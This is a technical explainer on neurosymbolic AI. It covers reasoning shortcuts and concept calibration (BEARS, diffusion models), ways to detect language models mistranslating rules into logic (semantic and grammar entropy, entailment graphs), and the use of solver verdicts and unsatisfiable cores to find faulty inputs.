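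2. Two assumptions make the ideal reachable. Invertibility means that each input comes from exactly one set of true concepts, so the image settles what it shows. Determinism means that each set of concepts leads to exactly one label. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, every network with perfect label accuracy is a weighted mixture of fixed readings that each have perfect label accuracy. The three columns of readings in the table above are examples. A large enough ensemble, meaning a group of networks whose outputs the system averages, can then reach the maximum entropy.
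3. BEARS trains the members of the ensemble one after another. The first learns only to predict labels. Each later member t maximises

 log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ average of members 1 to t) + γ₂ H(p_t(c | x))

The first term rewards correct labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it rewards the new member for predicting concepts differently from the group. The third rewards uncertainty in the new member's own predictions. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms. At prediction time, BEARS averages the members' concept probabilities, so concepts on which the members disagree get a high entropy.

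In theory the ensemble may need as many members as there are readings that fit the labels, and that number can be enormous. Marconato and colleagues used 5 members for most tasks and 20 for dashcam images. The invertibility assumption is also a restriction, since it fails when something blocks part of the camera's view or an ink blot covers a digit on a form.

### What the tests of BEARS found

Marconato and colleagues tested three architectures, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks, on MNIST-Half and a similar task, MNIST-Even-Odd. They tested only DeepProbLog on the dashcam images and on a puzzle about coloured shapes.

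On MNIST-Half, the unmodified systems got 98% to 99% of the labels right but only about 43% of the concepts. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 to 0.02 for labels and about 0.7 for concepts, so confidence in the answer gave no hint that the concepts were wrong. BEARS roughly halved the concept error on familiar sums and reduced it further on new ones:

| Concept ECE on MNIST-Half | Familiar sums, original | Familiar sums, BEARS | New sums, original | New sums, BEARS |
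|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Label accuracy on familiar sums stayed at 99%. Concept accuracy stayed at about 43%, since BEARS changes a system's confidence without correcting the concepts it has learned. All systems still got more than 90% of the new sums wrong. An ordinary ensemble, whose members don't have to disagree about concepts, left the concept ECE on familiar sums between 0.64 and 0.69.

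BEARS reported uncertainty about every digit except 0. Its uncertainty about 1 is warranted because the second shortcut also reads a 3 as a 1. A reported "1" can therefore be wrong, even though the training sums fix how the network must read an image of a 1.

MNIST-Even-Odd has more shortcuts, with 49 readings that fit the sums. With DeepProbLog, the concept ECE fell from 0.81 to 0.25 and label accuracy rose from 71% to 93%. With the semantic loss, the concept ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.34. But in both cases, almost none of the concepts were right.

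The dashcam dataset, BDD-OIA, has 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 72% on actions and 34% on concepts. BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.84 to 0.58 over all concepts. When concepts were grouped by the action they affect, the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for driving forward and stopping, and from 0.79 to 0.10 for turning right.

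Marconato and colleagues used the puzzle about coloured shapes to test whether the warnings save labelling work. Each object is a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or yellow, and the system must decide whether three images share a pattern. One observed shortcut was to infer every object's shape from its colour. The researchers gave the system the correct shape and colour of 10 red squares, then repeatedly asked for the labels of the 10 objects with the highest concept entropy. After 50 requests, BEARS identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own entropy worked no better than choosing them at random, and both strategies levelled off at about 75%. If the same held for the discount office, a clerk who labelled a few dozen well-chosen fields could correct a swap that thousands of past decisions had not revealed.

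These benefits require extra computation. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth member took nearly seven times as long as one for DeepProbLog alone, and total training time grows with the number of members.

### Why independent concepts cannot express the doubt

Averaging several networks may seem wasteful if one network could simply report 0.5 for each doubtful concept. Most neurosymbolic predictors can't do this without damaging their decisions, because they treat concepts as conditionally independent. Once the image is given, they compute the probability of an assignment by multiplying the probabilities of its concepts:

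p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(c_k | x)

The assumption makes the sum over assignments much faster to compute. In the pedestrian example, however, a network that assigned probability 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "red light" would give probability 0.25 to neither being present. The probability of stopping would fall to 0.75, although the correct decision is certain.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, demonstrate the problem with XOR, the logical function that is 1 when two values differ. The network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether they differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the right label every time. All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them learned the swapped digits.

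For a pair that shows 0 and 1, a network whose uncertainty reflects the shortcut should give 0.5 to (0,1) and 0.5 to (1,0). Each digit then has probability 0.5 of being a 1. A network that treats the digits as independent multiplies these probabilities, so it gives 0.25 to each of (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and each label gets probability 0.5. Such a network can keep its label accuracy only by committing to one reading. BEARS avoids this by averaging several of these networks, because the digits need not be independent in the average. If one member gives probability 1 to (0,1) and another gives probability 1 to (1,0), their average gives nothing to (0,0) or (1,1).

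A network that predicts each concept independently can rarely represent a mixture of shortcuts. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that it can do so only if the concepts in doubt can take any combination of values without changing the label. For example, the network can assign probability 1 to a pedestrian and leave the presence of a red light uncertain, since the car stops either way. But it can't represent certainty that one or the other is present while leaving open which one. It can represent every possible weighting of the shortcuts only if at most one concept is in doubt for each input.

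Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires had argued earlier in 2025 that independence is not a problem in practice. On their test task, a network that assumed independence learned the correct concepts and a more flexible one did not. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only when both digits are 1, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from those pairs and then learn what a 0 looks like from the rest.

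They compared both tasks using three kinds of network. The independent network predicts each digit separately, the joint network treats each pair of digits as one of four options, and the autoregressive network predicts the first digit, then uses that prediction to predict the second. They trained each network with the usual semantic loss and with a "uniform" loss, which rewards equal probability for every assignment that fits the label.

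| Network and loss | No shortcut: concept accuracy | No shortcut: concept ECE | XOR: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Joint, usual | 69.3% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive, usual | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Five combinations predicted more than 99% of the labels correctly on both tasks, but the independent network with the uniform loss got only about half of the XOR labels right. The results support the claim that independence prevents awareness, though they also show that dropping independence isn't enough. With the usual loss, the autoregressive network was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. The uniform loss fixed most of that overconfidence but made the concepts worse on the task without shortcuts. So none of these combinations is a safe default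 for an engineer who doesn't know whether a task has shortcuts.

### Diffusion models that let concepts depend on one another

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later design that adapts masked diffusion, a method that generates data by filling in blanks gradually. The network begins with every concept hidden. At each step, it predicts all hidden concepts independently, given the image and the concepts already revealed, and then reveals some of them. Each step therefore still needs little computation, but later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In the XOR task, the network could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then use that choice to give the second digit the opposite value. Over many runs, (0,1) and (1,0) would each appear half the time, and the label would always be right.

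The true concepts are not available during training, so the system samples a set of concepts that fits the known label, exactly or approximately, and hides part of that set. The three parts of the training objective reward the network for restoring the hidden concepts, predicting concepts that produce the correct label, and spreading its samples over many possible sets of concepts. To make a prediction, the system samples several sets of concepts, applies the rules to each and returns the most frequent label.

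On the digit task MNIST-Half, the better-calibrated of the two versions had a concept ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.37 for BEARS. It got 71% of the concepts right and solved 28% of the new sums, while BEARS got 43% of the concepts right and solved 6% of the sums. On MNIST-Even-Odd, its concept ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.29 for BEARS, but it got only 20% of the concepts right and still got almost all the new sums wrong. The training sums don't determine the correct reading of the digits in either task, so the higher concept accuracy must come partly from the network's own tendencies and may not carry over to other data.

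On the dashcam images, the diffusion model lost its advantage over BEARS. Both methods still had better-calibrated concept confidence than DeepProbLog, with an ECE of 0.19 for diffusion and 0.16 for BEARS, compared with 0.39 for DeepProbLog. Their F1 scores for actions were slightly lower, at 61.7% for diffusion and 60.8% for BEARS, compared with 63.7% for DeepProbLog. The paper that introduced BEARS reported much higher ECE values for the same dataset and methods, so these values are comparable only within each paper.

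Diffusion scales to problems too large for exact calculation. In one test, a network estimated the cost of crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map on a five-point scale, and a standard algorithm then found the lowest-cost path. There are 5⁹⁰⁰ possible cost assignments. The diffusion model found the right path in 97.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method.

This scale depends on approximations. Van Krieken and colleagues estimate part of the training signal from samples, leave out another part that would take too much computation, and replace the entropy term with a simpler quantity. They found that performance depended critically on the weights of the three parts of the objective. The method also needs either rules that compile into an efficient circuit or a label that splits into parts it can score separately, such as the cells of a path. A single yes-or-no decision can't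 be split this way, but the discount rule is short enough to compile.

### When the ensemble agrees on a mistake

BEARS relies on disagreement between ensemble members for its warnings, but the members can all learn the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues observed this when the weights γ₁ and γ₂ were too small compared with the reward for correct labels. The ensemble then assigns high confidence to the wrong concept, much as a single network would. If the weights are too large, the members differ but may predict labels less well. The best value of γ₁ ranged from 0.01 to 5 across tasks and architectures, so engineers can't copy a setting from one system to another. Measuring disagreement during tuning shows whether the members differ, but not whether they cover all the readings that fit the labels.

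Agreement between ensemble members doesn't prove that the labels fix a concept's meaning either. In the dashcam illustration by Marconato and colleagues, the averaged network is rightly confident about green lights because both members read them correctly. But the simplified rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and it doesn't mention green lights. If both members had misread them in the same way, the labels couldn't have corrected the error, and the ensemble would have been just as confident. An engineer can sometimes find concepts that the labels leave ambiguous by inspecting the rule, as with the interchangeable "student" and "over 65", and can then have a person label a few examples of them, however confident the ensemble is.

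Most of these experiments used small networks that learned their concepts from scratch. A vision-language model that reads the discount form already has some idea from its earlier training of what "student" means, which it couldn't get from the decisions alone. But further training only on grants and refusals would still not penalise a swap of "student" and "over 65". The August 2026 version of the tutorial includes foundation models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to a task, and large language models in its chapter on extensions and open problems.

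## Detecting errors in the translation from language to logic

A solver receives only the formula, not the original sentence, so it runs any well-formed and consistent formula, even one that mistranslates the sentence. Most methods for detecting mistranslations therefore have a language model translate the same sentence several times and compare the results.

Suppose the discount office samples five translations of "students or people over 65 with low income get the discount". Three have the narrow reading, student OR (over 65 AND low income), and two have the broad reading, (student OR over 65) AND low income. All five parse and run. A student with an income of 30,000 euros gets the discount under the three narrow translations but not under the two broad ones. A student with an income of 12,000 euros gets it under all five, so the disagreement doesn't affect him. The office means the broad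 reading, so it would be wrong to adopt the most common translation.

A language model can also write the answer into the formula that is supposed to establish it. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* prints several programs that a language model wrote for a question comparing Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. One program asserts that Genghis Khan's number is larger. Another sets the two numbers to 16 and 1, and a third requires his to be at least 1,000,000 and Caesar's to be at most 500,000. All three are consistent, so a solver gives them the same verdict, even though the comparison rests only on the model's assumptions.

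### Comparing verdicts and comparing formulas

The simplest check runs every sampled formula on the facts of a claim and reports the share that gives the most common answer. For the student with 30,000 euros the share is 0.6, and for the one with 12,000 euros it is 1. The office gets a warning only when the disagreement affects a student's answer, which saves work. But the office learns of the problem only when such a student applies, and the warning doesn't show which part of the formula is in doubt.

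A solver can compare two formulas F and G directly by searching for a case that satisfies exactly one of them:

(F AND NOT G) OR (G AND NOT F)

If no case satisfies one formula but not the other, the formulas are logically equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns such a case. For the discount rule, "narrow AND NOT broad" simplifies to "student AND NOT low income", and "broad AND NOT narrow" has no solution. The solver therefore returns a student whose income isn't low, before any such student has applied. A clerk can then say, without reading any logic, whether this student should get the discount.

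With many samples, the system can cluster equivalent formulas and compute the entropy of the cluster sizes, which researchers call semantic entropy. The 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a cloud security rule whose ten translations fell into clusters of four, three, two and one, with an entropy of 1.85 bits. Semantic entropy measures how much the translations vary in meaning but doesn't identify the differences between them.

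Equivalence tests also require the translations to share a vocabulary. If one translation contains "income < 15000" and another contains "low_income", the solver treats the two as unrelated until someone supplies a definition. Acar and Goldweber avoid this problem by requiring every translation to use names and data types generated from the published description of each cloud resource.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so comparing their syntax is a common substitute. In *NeuroSym-Cal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample ten programs for each problem and parse each into a syntax tree, which represents how its parts are nested. They remove superficial differences, such as those in variable names and formatting, and put programs with identical trees in the same cluster. A program's consensus score is the share of the ten samples in its cluster.

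This comparison can overstate disagreement when applied to logic. The formula "(student OR over 65) AND (student OR low income)" looks like the broad reading but is equivalent to the narrow one. A solver would put it in the narrow cluster, but a comparison of trees would probably put it in a separate cluster.

### A grammar fitted to the samples

Clusters treat each formula as a whole. To find the part on which the samples differ, *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* fits a probabilistic grammar to them. A grammar lists the ways in which a symbol such as "formula" can expand, for example into two formulas joined by "or". A probabilistic grammar also records how likely each expansion is. The method has five steps:

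1. The language model writes many programs for the same question in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. The researchers used 100 programs per question.
2. A parser identifies the grammar rules that each program uses.
3. For each symbol A, the system counts how often each of its rules occurs and estimates the rule's probability as

 p(r) = (C(r) + 1) / (C(A) + |R_A|)

 where C(r) is the count for rule r, C(A) is the count for all of A's rules together, and |R_A| is the number of rules available for A. The added 1 prevents a rule that never occurred from getting probability zero.
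4. The entropy of the symbol is

 H(A) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

 with the sum over all of A's rules.
5. An average over all symbols, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives the entropy of the whole grammar.

Suppose the grammar's symbol for the outermost connective of the discount rule can expand into "or" or "and". If 60 of 100 translations use "or" and 40 use "and", the probabilities are 61/102 and 41/102, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all 100 translations expand a two-option symbol the same way, its entropy is only 0.08 bits. The higher entropy shows that the two readings differ in the connective. With five samples the contrast would be much weaker, because the added 1s give even a unanimous choice an entropy of 0.59 bits.

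The result depends on how finely the grammar divides formulas into symbols. Both readings of the discount rule contain one "and", one "or" and three conditions, so a grammar that uses a single symbol for every formula, outer or inner, counts the same rules in both. Its entropy would then be the same whether the translations agreed or split between the two readings. The researchers can also record how deeply each rule is nested, which would separate the readings, but the probabilities in step 3 don't account for nesting.

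The researchers state that entropy within particular constructs predicts errors better than entropy over the whole grammar. But their tables show how well a score for the whole set of programs separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers don't test whether the construct with the highest entropy is the one the model got wrong, so the evidence better supports using the method to flag a translation that may be wrong than to locate the error within it.

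### How well disagreement predicts wrong answers

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested five models on four datasets. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. ProntoQA and ProofWriter ask what follows from stated facts and rules, and FOLIO asks the same about more natural sentences in first-order logic. For each question, a model gave five answers in words and wrote five SMT-LIB programs, which the solver Z3 then ran. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in words, followed by the percentage through the solver:

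| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 → 79.8 | 100 → 99.8 | 88.9 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 82.9 → 67.2 | 100 → 45.0 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8 → 77.6 | 99.4 → 74.4 | 94.2 → 49.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 → 53.6 | 98.2 → 90.0 | 49.0 → 66.6 | 90.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6 → 45.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 40.6 → 75.4 | 90.2 → 73.2 |

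The two headline figures, +34.8% and −44.5%, are changes in percentage points for different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gained on ProofWriter, and o3-mini lost on FOLIO. DeepSeek-v3 lost 55 points on ProntoQA. The abstract associates the losses with "factual" tasks, but FOLIO is a logic dataset, so a solver doesn't necessarily help with logic tasks. The researchers advise readers to ignore DeepSeek-R1's solver result on ProofWriter because they couldn't complete that run.

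Many of the faulty translations erred in the same direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 37 of the 42 false statements in FOLIO when it answered in words, but none when it used the solver. On StrategyQA, Flash Lite with the solver correctly answered "no" in only 12 of 281 cases. Formulas that are too loose would produce this pattern, since a solver can almost always satisfy them.

The researchers then tested which signals could predict these errors. The probabilities DeepSeek-v3 gave to its own words were weak predictors, and their entropy had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.70 across the four datasets. The tests of the grammar method left out FOLIO, where the models had trouble producing usable programs. The researchers also combined all the signals using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that has to be trained on questions with known answers.

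| Model and dataset | AUROC, grammar entropy | AUROC, agreement of solver verdicts | AUROC, learned combination | Error rate, before and after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.1% → 0%, abstaining on 5% |
| Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 18.7% → 16.0%, abstaining on 5% |
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 22.0% → 15.6%, abstaining on 10% |
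| DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 37.0% → 33.7%, abstaining on 5% |

The AUROC of 0.93 that the abstract reports for logic is much less informative than it looks, because an error rate of 1.1% corresponds to one wrong answer in about 94. The AUROC therefore means that this single error had a higher grammar entropy than about 93% of the correct answers. The researchers compared 25 measures, and with only one error to find, some would rank it high by chance. On the same dataset, Flash Lite made many more errors, and grammar entropy detected them little better than random guessing.

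The reported error reductions of 14% to 100% also need careful interpretation because they depend on the initial number of errors. The 100% reduction came from removing o3-mini's only error on ProofWriter. DeepSeek-v3's error rate on StrategyQA fell by only 9%, which is below the reported range, but the selection was as good as it could be. With 37 wrong answers in 100, abstaining on five can at best leave 32 wrong in 95, or 33.7%, which is the rate the learned combination reached. For o3-mini on StrategyQA, the rates imply that eight of the ten withheld answers were wrong. The combination therefore chose well which answers to withhold, but most of the errors remained among the answers it gave.

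Grammar entropy was poorly calibrated even where it ranked errors well. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, its expected calibration error was 0.44, so a system couldn't compare its value directly with, say, the probability of a misread digit. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may fail less often or in other ways.

### Ordering the translations by strength

Even with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, Acar and Goldweber found that translations disagreed for 20 of 64 cloud security rules. Their method, the entailment graph, judges translations by whether they are safe for a particular use, not by how common they are. A formula that someone enforces must be sufficient, meaning that the original rule accepts every case the formula accepts. A formula that someone assumes must be necessary, meaning that it holds whenever the rule does. The discount office pays out on accepted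 claims, so it needs a sufficient formula to avoid paying people who aren't entitled.

One formula is stronger than another if it accepts only some of the cases that the other accepts. The broad reading of the discount rule is stronger than the narrow one, because everyone who qualifies under the broad reading also qualifies under the narrow one, but not the reverse. A solver makes these comparisons for every pair of clusters, and the result is a graph with arrows from stronger to weaker formulas. Two formulas describe the difference along each arrow:

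- The co-residual, "weaker AND NOT stronger", describes the extra cases that the weaker formula accepts.
- The residual, "IF weaker THEN stronger", is the condition that turns the weaker formula back into the stronger one.

For the discount rule, the co-residual is "student AND NOT low income", and the residual is its negation.

A language model then reads the original rule and its context and answers one question per arrow. The downward search begins with the strongest formulas. At each arrow, the model checks whether all the extra cases satisfy the rule, and if so, the search moves to the weaker formula. It ends with the weakest formulas that are still sufficient. The upward search begins with the weakest formulas and moves to a stronger one whenever the rule guarantees the residual. It ends with the strongest formulas that are still necessary.

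In the discount example, the question for the downward search is whether every student without a low income should get the discount. For the upward search, it is whether every student who gets the discount must have a low income. A cautious model that can't tell from the wording answers no to both. The downward search then stays at the broad reading and the upward search at the narrow one. The cases between them are the ambiguity that remains:

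ambiguity = (all necessary formulas found) AND NOT (any sufficient formula found) AND context

Here, it is "student AND NOT low income". The office can ask whoever wrote the rule about these students and enforce the broad reading until they answer.

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the model never wrongly answers "yes", every formula from the downward search is sufficient, even if the translations are poor. A wrong "no" only makes the result stricter than necessary. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The guarantee is conditional because no proof can establish that a language model judges an English sentence correctly.

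The cloud rule with ten translations shows how this differs from a vote. The rule requires logging for all methods in a stage of API Gateway, Amazon's service for running web interfaces. Four translations required logging for every method but allowed a stage with no methods. Three also required the stage to have at least one method. Amazon treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so a vote would choose the first formula and miss a violation. The entailment graph selected the stricter formula and reduced the ambiguity to "the stage has no methods".

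More context can lead both searches to the same formula. In another example, the rule is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, and the translations combine signed tokens, lists of approved addresses, and encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity. If the context includes a card-industry standard that requires proof of authorisation for payments, both searches end at the same formula, which requires a two-way identity check and a token. If the context requires only two independent layers of protection, the searches end at different formulas, and it remains unclear whether a second layer other than a token or an address list would be acceptable.

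To test the method, Acar and Goldweber deployed valid and invalid configurations to Amazon's cloud to confirm what each rule permits. On the 20 rules with disagreement, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent translation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
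| Model judges each translation separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third method used the same language model as the entailment graph but asked it whether each whole formula was sufficient. Its poor result suggests that a model judges a small set of extra cases more reliably than a whole formula. However, 20 rules is a small sample, and zero failures in 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

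A larger test on 152 statements did find failures. A language model flagged 13 of the graph's selections, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In ten cases, none of the available translations was sufficient, and in three the model had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so the model may have made this error more than three times. In the 20-rule test, the researchers had a solver check the 30 yes answers against the expert's formulas. It confirmed 22 and refuted one. It couldn't decide the other seven because some of the context existed only in ordinary language.

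### When every translation shares the misreading

All these comparisons can detect an error only if at least one translation differs from the others. If a language model misreads a sentence in the same way every time, the samples agree and the entropy is zero. The repeated error then gets the same perfect consensus score as a repeated correct answer, which Liu and colleagues call confidence saturation. All the translations were equivalent for 44 of the 64 cloud rules, so disagreement could not reveal any errors there. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found the same tendency in their 2023 tests with ambiguous sentences.

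Comparing the solver's answer with the answer the model gives in words can miss errors. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, o3-mini's answers in words matched the solver's on every StrategyQA question in the uncertainty test, although 22% of the solver's answers were wrong. A system that warned only when the two answers differed would have missed all of these errors.

Liu and colleagues try to distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement on wrong ones by having the model review its finished program and rate its correctness from 0 to 100. A small neural network combines this rating with the consensus score, the lengths of the program and the reasoning, and a measure of how many branches the program has. The network learns from problems with known solutions how far to lower its confidence when consensus is high but the self-rating is low. Liu and colleagues tested the method with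 three open models on programming problems and report better calibration than methods based on word probabilities or agreement alone.

They also note that the ratings don't separate errors from correct programs perfectly. A model that reviews its finished program can find a slip it made while writing, but it has a harder time finding a misunderstanding of the task, because it may misunderstand the task again during the review. For example, a model that takes "with low income" to apply only to pensioners would find nothing wrong with the narrow formula.

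Another approach checks a formula by translating it back into ordinary language. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to turn a description into a propositional formula, which joins simple true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The model then restates the formula in English, and the system compares this restatement with the original description using TF-IDF, which measures how many words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. The system accepts the formula only if the similarity is at least 75% and the formula passes structural checks, such as whether it mentions all the expected symbols.

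This filter did not improve accuracy in a test on 2,100 logic puzzles. The solver's verdict was correct for 94.46% of all the translations and for about 94% of the 1,422 (about 68%) that passed the similarity threshold. The system would still have sent the remaining third of the puzzles to a person. Liu, Srivastva and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't test whether the sentence and the formula have the same meaning.

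Even the 94.46% overstates how faithful the translations were. The verdict was correct for 99.81% of the puzzles with a solution but only 89.13% of those without one. If a translation leaves out a condition, a solvable puzzle remains solvable, so the verdict is still correct even though the formula is wrong. The omission can change the verdict only if the puzzle has no solution.

The discount rule shows why shared words are a poor test. The narrow formula could be translated back as "students, or people over 65 with low income, get the discount". This matches the original sentence except for the commas, so it would get a perfect similarity score. The broad formula might be translated back as "students or people over 65 get the discount if they have low income". The extra words would lower its score, so the filter would rank the wrong formula higher. A back-translation that spells out consequences,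 such as "a student gets the discount whatever their income", would be more useful if someone who knows the office's intention reads it.

A second, independent translator can expose a misreading that the first one repeats. Suppose two translators each misread one rule in ten, always in the same wrong way. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong formula for about one rule in a hundred. If they misread the same rules, they will agree on a wrong formula for one rule in ten, and the second translator will expose no errors. Two translations by one model are closer to the second case, as DeepSeek's repeated errors in the CPUNeSy experiments showed. A different model may do better, but models that learned from similar text may also tend to produce the same reading of an ambiguous sentence.

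Entailment graphs could in principle catch a shared misreading. Acar and Goldweber's full procedure starts from a formula that accepts nothing, so the model must first judge whether each of the strongest translations is sufficient by itself. Their implementation skips this step and assumes that they are. In one of their logged examples, the rule says that a server with a certain network setting must be "Nitro-based", which refers to a family of Amazon hardware. According to the model's description, the stronger of the two translations requires only that the configuration name some server type. The model correctly rejected the weaker translation, but the stronger one, as described, would still accept a server of the wrong type. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the translations, answered the questions about them and flagged suspect results in the larger test, so the same misreading could pass through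 all three steps.

Cases with known answers don't have this weakness, because they come from outside the model. If the discount office runs the formula on past claims that a clerk decided correctly, one high-income student whom the clerk refused will expose the narrow reading, even if every sampled translation contains it. The office can also write such a case itself, but it has to think of one where the two readings give different answers. A solver can find that case only if at least one translation has the other reading.

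## What a solver's answer reveals about its inputs

Comparing several translations exposes an error only if the translations differ. A solver can also expose errors in a single set of inputs if the facts from the form and the formulas from the language model contradict one another. It can then narrow the fault down to a few of those facts and formulas.

### What each verdict means

A solver returns "satisfiable" and an example if some set of values meets all the constraints, and "unsatisfiable" if none does. Deciding whether an applicant gets a discount takes two searches, one that combines the facts and the rule with "this applicant gets the discount" and another that combines them with "this applicant doesn't get it".

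| With "gets it" | With "doesn't get it" | What the inputs imply | AWS's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The applicant gets the discount | VALID |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The applicant doesn't get it | INVALID |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Neither, so the decision is open | SATISFIABLE |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The inputs contradict one another | IMPOSSIBLE |

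AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written rules. The last column gives the service's label for a reply that grants the discount, following the definitions in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

An open decision usually means that a fact is missing. If a 70-year-old leaves the income field blank, the rule permits both outcomes. But a faulty formula can also leave a decision open. If the language model wrote only "if these conditions hold, the applicant gets the discount", the formula doesn't exclude anyone else from getting it, so the solver can never establish a refusal. Open decisions on complete forms therefore suggest an error in the formula.

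When a problem has several solutions, some solvers can work out what the solutions have in common. *VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) connects a language model to IDP-Z3, a solver that can list the facts true in every solution, the range of values a quantity can take and the symbols whose values matter. A 40-year-old non-student with an illegible income gets no discount in any solution, so nobody needs to ask about the income, but the 70-year-old's claim does depend on income.

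Contradictory inputs can mislead a system that runs only one of the two searches. It might find that "doesn't get it" is unsatisfiable and conclude that the applicant gets the discount, although the same inputs would also prove the opposite. AWS's example of contradictory input is an employee who claims to be both full time and part time. The rules can also cause contradictions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against rules without an "if", such as "the employee is eligible for parental leave". The solver treats this as a fact about everyone, so any description of an ineligible employee contradicts it.

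"Unknown" means the solver stopped without deciding, often because the formula contains arithmetic for which it has no complete method. A timeout means it ran out of time. AWS labels this case TOO_COMPLEX and has separate labels for text that it couldn't translate or found ambiguous. Neither result is evidence that the inputs are sound. But if "gets it" is satisfiable and the other search times out, the answer still shows that the inputs are at least consistent and don't imply a refusal.

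A finished search can also have a limited scope. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes bounded model checking, in which a solver looks for a violation within the first k steps of a program. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no violation occurs in those k steps, but one could still occur in the next step.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

Suppose the discount office adds a birth year and a pension field to its form. The vision module reads one form as "born 2010", "receives a pension" and "income 12,000 euros". The language model has translated a rule as "anyone who receives a pension is at least 60". Someone born in 2010 is at most 16 in 2026, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

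An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that already contradict one another. It is minimal if removing any one of its members makes the rest consistent. The simplest way to find a minimal core is deletion filtering, which tries removing each constraint in turn:

1. Without the income, the constraints still conflict, so the income stays out.
2. Without the birth year, they are consistent, so the birth year goes back in.
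3. Without the pension, they are consistent, so the pension goes back in.
4. Without the pension rule, they are consistent, so the rule goes back in.

The birth year, the pension and the rule form the minimal core. The method needs one solver call per constraint.

A correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the remaining ones consistent. Here, each of the three items is a correction set by itself. To find one, a program can add the constraints one at a time, skipping any that would contradict those already added. The skipped constraints form a minimal correction set. Which set it finds depends on the order, so the program should add the most trusted constraints first.

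Every correction set must include at least one member of every core. Suppose the form also lists a driving licence from 1975. That conflicts with "born 2010" even without the pension rule, so there are now two minimal cores. Removing the birth year resolves both, while keeping it means removing the licence and either the pension or the rule. *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names MARCO among the programs that use this relation between cores and correction sets to list all minimal cores.

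A core can contain only constraints that the system treats as possibly wrong. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) applies deletion filtering to programs that a language model wrote for scheduling, seating and similar problems. The method treats the problem's data as fixed and examines only the model's constraints. On the pension form, it would identify only the rule, not the misread year.

### Using a core to repair a translation

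Callewaert and colleagues run a satisfiability check on the translated background knowledge before anyone asks a question. A description of how a domain works should be consistent, so they take a contradiction as a sign of mistranslation and show the language model a minimal set of conflicting statements. This inference is less certain for a complete problem because, as Sarkar observes, "unsatisfiable" can mean either that the model invented a constraint or that the problem has no solution.

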